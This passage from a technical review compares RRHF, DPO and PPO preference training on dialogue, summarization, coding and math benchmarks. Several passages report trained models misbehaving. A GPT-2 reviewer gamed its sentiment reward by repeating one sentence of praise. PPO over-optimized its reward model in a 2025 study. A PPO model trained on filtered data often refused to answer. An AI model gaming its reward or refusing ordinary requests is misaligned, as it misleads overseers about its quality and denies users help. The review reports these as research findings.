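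The choice of training pairs affects both DPO and PPO. When Xu's team filtered the SafeRLHF pairs for PPO as they had for DPO, PPO's share of safe responses stayed between 92.6% and 99.5%, a much narrower range than DPO's. But PPO's helpfulness varied much more than DPO's. It rose from 1.69 to 5.88 when the team removed pairs of two unsafe responses. When they also removed pairs of two safe responses, the model often refused to answer and its helpfulness fell to −8.04. The team concludes that the data affects DPO more, which is true of safety but not of helpfulness.

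Developers can change the sampling temperature after training. At a temperature of 0, the model always picks the most likely token, and higher values add variety. Rafailov's team found that temperature affected DPO's summaries much less than PPO's, which could become no better than the base model's at high temperatures. When people compared PPO's summaries at temperatures of 1 and 0, they preferred the version at 1 only 17% of the time.

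### RRHF's loss weights and sampling choices

Of the three methods, RRHF has the least evidence about sensitivity to settings. Yuan and colleagues used one learning rate throughout and reported no tests of others. They trained for three passes over the data without stopping early, and the average reward peaked during the third. They also found that reward rose as the loss fell, so a developer can track a run from the loss alone. This is an advantage over DPO, whose accuracy on held-out pairs can keep improving while the policy's responses get worse.

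Changing the method of generating responses had modest effects. For Alpaca, the final reward was −1.03 with ordinary beam search, about the same with diverse beam search, which forces the responses to differ, and −0.96 with random sampling. LLaMA and the further fine-tuned Alpaca did slightly better with ordinary beam search than with diverse beam search. These differences are much smaller than the effect of the responses' source.

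The balance between RRHF's ranking and imitation losses is a riskier setting. The default equal weights worked on chat data but failed badly in Wang, Li and colleagues' mathematics tests, so a developer who applies RRHF to a new kind of task should expect to tune the weight of the ranking loss.

When RRHF samples responses during training, it needs settings it was meant to avoid. Yuan's team acknowledges that this online version needs a KL coefficient and a refresh interval for the responses. They tested it on a GPT-2 model that continued movie reviews, with a reward for positive sentiment. Without a KL penalty, the average reward rose from 0.539 to 0.990, but the model had learned to add the same sentence of praise to different reviews. With a coefficient of 0.1, the reward was 0.635, so the penalty removed most of the gain along with the repetition. Raising the coefficient from zero to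 0.1 lowered PPO's reward on the same task from 0.796 to 0.626.

Meng and colleagues' tuned runs test RRHF more fairly than comparisons that use the 2023 defaults, but they do not show how RRHF behaves at badly chosen learning rates. A developer who wants to know that still has to run a learning-rate sweep.

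## Head-to-head results of the three methods

In 2023, the RRHF and DPO papers each reported that their new method did as well as PPO or better. Later comparisons have had more mixed results.

### RRHF against PPO

Yuan and colleagues trained three models with 7 billion parameters on the Helpful and Harmless data, using each method in turn. The table gives the average reward-model score of the responses, and higher is better:

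| Starting model | Before training | After PPO | After RRHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | −1.89 | −1.62 | −1.34 |
| Alpaca | −1.18 | −1.03 | −1.03 |
| Alpaca with extra fine-tuning | −1.46 | −1.25 | −1.19 |

RRHF tied with PPO on Alpaca and beat it on the other two. RRHF scored −0.96 on Alpaca with randomly sampled responses. Untrained Alpaca scores about the same, −0.97, when the reward model picks the best of four responses.

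The reward model that scored these responses had also ranked RRHF's training data and supplied PPO's rewards. This treats the two methods equally, but the scores measure how well each method optimizes for that particular reward model. Badly written responses can also score well. RRHF raised LLaMA's score but also raised its perplexity from 21 to 67, compared with 43 under PPO. Collecting the training responses with ordinary beam search gave LLaMA a better score under RRHF, −1.27, and a perplexity of only 17, so the original set of responses probably caused the high perplexity.

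Human judges found no real difference between the Alpaca policies trained with RRHF and PPO. They preferred RRHF's answer 27% of the time and PPO's 25%, and called the other 48% ties. Against the preferred responses in the dataset, RRHF won 59% and lost 11%, but those responses were a weak baseline. They scored −1.24, lower than Alpaca did before any preference training.

Quick comparisons of this kind can miss safety problems, as an example in the paper shows. A user has just heard that vinegar whitens clothes and is thinking of using Clorox, a bleach, as well. The RRHF model answers that Clorox works too and suggests baking soda. The response in the dataset warns only that Clorox is more toxic than vinegar. Neither response mentions that mixing bleach with vinegar releases chlorine gas. The RRHF answer is the more dangerous of the two, even though it is more detailed, which Yuan's team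 counts as a strength of RRHF's answers.

### DPO against PPO

Rafailov and colleagues first compared the methods on movie reviews, where the goal was positive sentiment and a classifier supplied the true reward. This let them measure how much reward each method gained for a given KL divergence. They did 22 training runs across several methods, with beta between 0.05 and 5 for DPO and a target KL divergence between 3 and 12 for PPO, and tested the policies every 100 steps. DPO earned more reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence.

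PPO did worse than DPO even when it trained on the classifier's own scores, so errors in a learned reward model can't explain the gap. The two methods have the same ideal solution, so PPO must have fallen short in optimization. The setup also favored DPO, because a GPT-2 model had written the stored pairs and they resembled the policy's own output.

GPT-4 compared each policy's summaries of Reddit posts with human-written ones. DPO won about 61% of these comparisons and PPO about 57%, each at its best sampling temperature. When people compared the two policies directly, they chose DPO's summary in 58% of 272 judgments. The standard error is about 3 points, so this lead is unlikely to be due to chance.

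The DPO and PPO policies then summarized news articles, which neither had trained on. At a temperature of 0, DPO won 36% of comparisons with the reference summaries and PPO won 26%. At 0.25, the figures were 31% and 23%. DPO kept its lead even though PPO had also trained on extra unlabeled Reddit posts, which might have helped it generalize.

The dialogue experiment did not compare DPO directly with PPO because it had no working PPO baseline. Rafailov's team tried a public PPO model trained on the Helpful and Harmless data, but could not find a prompt or temperature at which it beat Pythia-2.8B, a model with no preference training. They used best-of-128 sampling as a rough substitute for PPO, and DPO did about as well or better.

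That public model came from the dialogue example in trlX, the library from which Yuan's team also took its PPO settings. Much of the early evidence that simpler methods could match PPO on dialogue therefore depends on one library's implementation of PPO.

### All three methods on one dialogue dataset

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* includes a rare comparison of all three methods. The team trained 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models on the Helpful and Harmless data and scored them with a reward model that had played no part in training:

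| Method | Average reward |
|---|---|
| RRHF | 0.523 |
| SFT | 0.532 |
| DPO | 0.611 |
| Iterative DPO | 0.678 |
| PPO | 0.718 |

PPO improved on the SFT model by more than twice as much as DPO did. Iterative DPO closed about 63% of the gap between DPO and PPO, which fits the other evidence that fresh responses account for much of PPO's advantage. PPO scored 0.706 even before the team made its three improvements, so careful tuning doesn't explain the result.

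RRHF did slightly worse than the SFT model, but it is unclear whether the comparison was fair. The paper doesn't specify which responses RRHF trained on, and its appendix lists settings for DPO and PPO but not for RRHF. RRHF also needs good responses for the model to imitate, and the dataset has only two responses per prompt, many of them mediocre.

If RRHF received only those two responses, its poor score is consistent with Yuan and colleagues' tests, in which training on the dataset's pairs alone made Alpaca worse. If Xu's team did collect extra responses, the result is much stronger evidence against RRHF.

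*Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment* (2023), which uses the same dataset, also suggests that two responses are too few for ranking methods. It introduces a method that, like RRHF, trains on a ranked list. Adding a third response, written by a language model, improved every model in the comparison, and extending the list to as many as five generally helped further. Variety mattered as well as quality. Adding one response from OpenAI's Curie model and one from Alpaca worked better than adding two from Alpaca, although Curie's responses were worse than Alpaca's.

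### Competition programming

The widest gap between DPO and PPO was on CodeContest, the harder of the two programming benchmarks Xu's team used. In the main comparison, PPO solved 22.4% of the problems, the SFT model solved 15.2% and DPO solved none.

DPO's score of zero on CodeContest means that it destroyed an ability the model already had. On APPS, the easier benchmark, DPO came within a few points of PPO when training started from an SFT model. The CodeContest result is therefore better evidence that DPO can break down badly than that it can't learn from programming data.

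PPO also received more reliable feedback in these experiments, because tests scored every new program the model generated and there was no reward model to exploit. CodeContest is therefore a poor guide to tasks such as open-ended writing, where PPO has to rely on a learned reward model.

### DPO and PPO across five datasets

Ivison and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of DPO and PPO on general abilities. They started from Tülu 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, and trained it on five preference datasets. For each dataset, DPO trained directly on the preference pairs, while PPO used a reward model trained on the same pairs and generated responses to the same prompts. The table gives averages over six categories of ability, measured with 11 benchmarks. The starting model averaged 56.8.

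| Dataset | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| Helpful and Harmless | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO came out ahead every time, by 0.7 points on average and 1.2 at most. In mathematics its lead reached 2.5 points. The average difference is statistically significant, but it is small, and it combines gains and losses in different abilities:

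| Ability | PPO's average lead over DPO |
|---|---|
| Coding | 2.9 |
| Safety | 2.3 |
| Reasoning | 1.3 |
| Instruction following | 0.1 |
| Factual knowledge | −0.1 |
| Truthfulness | −2.5 |

PPO's safety gain over DPO comes entirely from Chatbot Arena, whose volunteers seem to prefer more toxic answers. Training on their votes lowered the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with DPO and to 79.4 with PPO. On the other four datasets, PPO was about 0.2 points behind DPO on safety. Nectar, a dataset of model-written responses, similarly affects the truthfulness comparison. PPO scored 8 points lower than DPO on truthfulness when trained on Nectar, but 2.2 points higher when trained on UltraFeedback.

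In coding, PPO's lead comes more from DPO lowering the score than from PPO raising it. The starting model scored 45.1, and the averages after training were 43.5 for DPO and 46.4 for PPO. In reasoning, Ivison's team noticed that PPO models were far more likely to work through a problem step by step, even without examples of this in the prompt, which may explain some of the gain.

The choice of data made a much larger difference than the choice of method. Across 14 datasets, Tülu 2 models trained with DPO had averages from 51.5 to 61.0. Changing the labels alone can matter as much as switching to PPO, which gave an average gain of 0.7 points. Each response in UltraFeedback has an overall score and separate scores for qualities such as helpfulness, and building the pairs from the average of the separate scores instead of the overall score also raised DPO's result by 0.7 points, from 60.3 to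 61.0. More pairs did not guarantee a better model. HelpSteer, with about 9,000 pairs, gave an average of 58.0, and the Helpful and Harmless data, with about 159,000, gave 58.1.

### Larger reward models and targeted prompts

PPO can benefit from a better reward model, whereas DPO doesn't use one. The 70-billion-parameter reward model barely raised PPO's overall average, but it was clearly better than the 13-billion-parameter one at picking responses. When Ivison and colleagues had each reward model choose the best of 16 answers from the starting model, the 13-billion-parameter one raised the average by 5.8 points and the 70-billion-parameter one by 10.3. These averages cover only the benchmarks that require longer answers, so they aren't directly comparable with PPO's. Still, PPO evidently gained little from the larger model's extra ability.

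Mathematics was the exception, especially when PPO was trained on suitable prompts. PPO doesn't need labeled prompts, so the team could use questions from the GSM8K training set. With these and a 70-billion-parameter reward model, accuracy rose from 46% to 62%. The smallest reward model trained only on UltraFeedback did worse with mathematical prompts than with its usual ones, probably because it couldn't score unfamiliar material accurately.

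A repeat of the experiment on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 gave a similar ranking, along with one serious failure:

| Training of Llama 3 8B | Average | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 61.3 | 58.6 |
| DPO | 64.1 | 56.2 |
| PPO, 8-billion-parameter reward model | 64.9 | 57.0 |
| PPO, 70-billion-parameter reward model | 65.8 | 60.8 |
| The same, with added mathematics and coding prompts | 58.9 | 40.6 |

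PPO's extra inputs create more opportunities to improve a model, but also to harm it. The added prompts were expected to improve reasoning but lowered the reasoning score by 20 points. On Tülu 2, the same mixture of prompts had lowered it by less than a point.

Some people in the industry believe that PPO's advantage over DPO is much larger than the published gap. In Interconnects' *RLHF roundup*, Lambert, who worked on the study with Ivison, explains that the team wanted to see whether PPO works "as well as industry says it does". Off-the-record conversations had suggested an average advantage of well above 5%. Those claims did not specify the benchmarks, so outsiders cannot check them.

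### DPO against RRHF in mathematics

*Learning from Saturated Data*, by Hanno Hiss and colleagues at ETH Zurich, compares DPO with a modified RRHF. The June 2026 study tests whether a model can still learn from questions it already answers correctly. The team had Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small model without instruction tuning, attempt each question eight times and kept the questions it got right every time. A scorer then ranked the solutions by quality.

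DPO trained on the best and worst solutions to each question, while RRHF trained on the full ranking. The modified RRHF multiplies each pair's ranking penalty by a number between 0.5 and 1 that grows with the difference in quality. In a separate test, removing this weighting lowered accuracy only slightly, from 39.75% to 39.62%.

The team tried several scorers. One was the model itself, choosing the better of two solutions. Another was Qwen3-30B, a stronger model. A third ranked solutions by the model's average certainty about each token it wrote, with no judge at all. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved on the first attempt, after training on arithmetic or on GSM8K:

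| Training | Scorer | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10.63 | 67.83 |
| SFT | – | 19.38 | 68.10 |
| DPO | Model's certainty | 16.28 | 71.17 |
| RRHF | Model's certainty | 29.25 | 70.50 |
| DPO | The model itself | 13.97 | 69.34 |
| RRHF | The model itself | 21.16 | 55.43 |
| DPO | Qwen3-30B | – | 75.52 |
| RRHF | Qwen3-30B | – | 70.29 |
| DPO | Random | – | 67.74 |
| RRHF | Random | – | 64.57 |

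On arithmetic (long sums and subtractions), RRHF with its best scorer beat DPO by 13 points, and DPO did worse than plain SFT. On GSM8K, DPO beat RRHF by about 5 points when Qwen3-30B ranked the solutions, but the results were too close to separate when certainty was the scorer.

Hiss's team suggests that DPO did better on GSM8K because its implicit KL constraint keeps the policy near the reference model, whereas RRHF has only its imitation term. They offer this as a plausible but untested explanation. It can't be complete, because RRHF lacked the same constraint on arithmetic and won easily.

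The results with the random scorer give some support to the idea. Random rankings contain no information, so training on them with a well-restrained method should change the model little and do little harm. DPO stayed within 0.1 points of the untrained model. RRHF fell by more than 3 points, probably because of its ranking loss, since its imitation term was still copying correct solutions.

Bad rankings hurt RRHF even more than random ones. On GSM8K, the small model's judgments tended to be the opposite of Qwen3-30B's, with an average rank correlation of −0.20. When the small model ranked the solutions, RRHF fell 12 points below the untrained model, while DPO gained 1.5 points. The team points out that RRHF fits the whole ranking and so picks up more of the scorer's bias than DPO, which uses only the best and worst solutions. RRHF also trains the model to imitate the solution the scorer ranks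 first.

Much of RRHF's success on arithmetic seems to come from its imitation term, since SFT alone, which trains the model to copy correct working, almost doubled the share of problems solved. On GSM8K, SFT added only 0.3 points, and comparisons from a good judge helped more.

In tests on difficult arithmetic problems, the ranking loss helped only when its weight was small. Removing the imitation term cut accuracy from 39.75% to 6.69%, below that of the untrained model. Removing the cut-off at zero from the ranking loss lowered accuracy by about 3 percentage points.

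DPO's results depended heavily on beta. The team trained on easier arithmetic with the model as its own judge, at a learning rate of 5e-6 for four passes:

| Beta | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.06% |
| 0.3 | 6.50% |
| 0.5 | 8.75% |
| 2 | 12.81% |
| 5 | 13.56% |

In the runs by Hiss's team, DPO halved the model's accuracy when beta was 0.1, the usual default. The best beta was 5, the highest value tested, so a higher one might have done better. Beta mattered much less in the dialogue runs by Xu's team, which were shorter and used a lower learning rate. However, the learning rates aren't strictly comparable, because Hiss's team trained small added matrices instead of all the weights. Hiss's team attributes the need for a high beta to noisy labels and notes that Tülu 3's developers made a similar observation.

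These experiments used one small model and an unusual kind of data, so the tuned comparison by Meng and colleagues is more relevant to general chat. In that comparison, DPO improved all four models more than RRHF did.

### How judges, tuning and data change the results

A change in the judge's instructions can reverse a result. Rafailov's team gave GPT-4 two different prompts for comparing DPO's summaries with PPO's:

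| Judge | Share of comparisons won by DPO |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, asked which summary covers the important points better | 47% |
| GPT-4, also asked which is more concise | 54% |
| People | 58% |

PPO would have won with the first prompt. The main results use the second because, with the first, GPT-4 favored longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. That choice was reasonable, but a 4-point lead such as 61% against 57% depends on the prompt's wording. Human judgment is also an imperfect standard, since two people judging the same pair of DPO and PPO summaries agreed only 65% of the time.

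The choice of benchmark has a similar effect. In experiments by Ivison and colleagues, PPO beat DPO by an average of 3.4 points on AlpacaEval 2, but the two methods barely differed on instruction following as a whole, which includes that benchmark. Longer PPO training kept raising AlpacaEval scores in their experiments but lowered accuracy on GSM8K and on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. The benchmark used to decide when to stop training can therefore change which method wins.

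Teams also tend to spend more effort on the method they are investigating. Yuan's team used borrowed settings for PPO, while Xu's team improved PPO and reported no settings for RRHF. Hiss's team tuned DPO and RRHF more evenly, trying several learning rates, batch sizes and training lengths for each, plus five values of DPO's beta and five of RRHF's ranking weight. It reported the best configuration of each method.

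PPO can also lose when its reward model fails. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), DPO beat PPO because PPO severely over-optimized its reward model. The paper proposes a fix for this problem, so its team had good reason to study conditions in which ordinary PPO does badly. But other teams have produced the same failure, and PPO also trailed versions of DPO in some of the tests by Spangher's and He's teams.

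The three methods train on different data even when given the same labels. PPO adds its own responses and RRHF can add those of stronger models, while basic DPO has only the labeled pairs. Lambert concludes that the choice among DPO and its variants matters far less than the starting model and the data. The 14-dataset comparison supports that view and suggests the same is true of the choice between DPO and PPO on general tasks.

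### What developers use

Developers have used both PPO and DPO in well-known models. In April 2024, Xu's team wrote that ChatGPT and Claude were trained with a reward model and an actor-critic algorithm, a type that includes PPO. Meta trained Llama 2 Chat with SFT and then PPO. Ivison and colleagues list Tülu 2, Zephyr and Mixtral-Instruct as strong open models from the same period that were trained with DPO.

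Newer open models often combine methods. Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, for example, went through DPO and then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. For the reinforcement learning stage, many developers have moved from PPO to simpler algorithms that still sample from the policy. DeepSeek used GRPO to train its R1 reasoning model in 2025. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, reports that GRPO greatly reduces computation. The survey also describes REINFORCE++, which, like GRPO, drops the value model and keeps PPO's clipping.

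RRHF has had less direct use, and Hiss's team treats it as a starting point for modification, but newer methods also combine comparison and imitation. For example, Regularized Preference Optimization, which the same survey covers, adds an SFT loss on the preferred response to the DPO loss to limit over-optimization.
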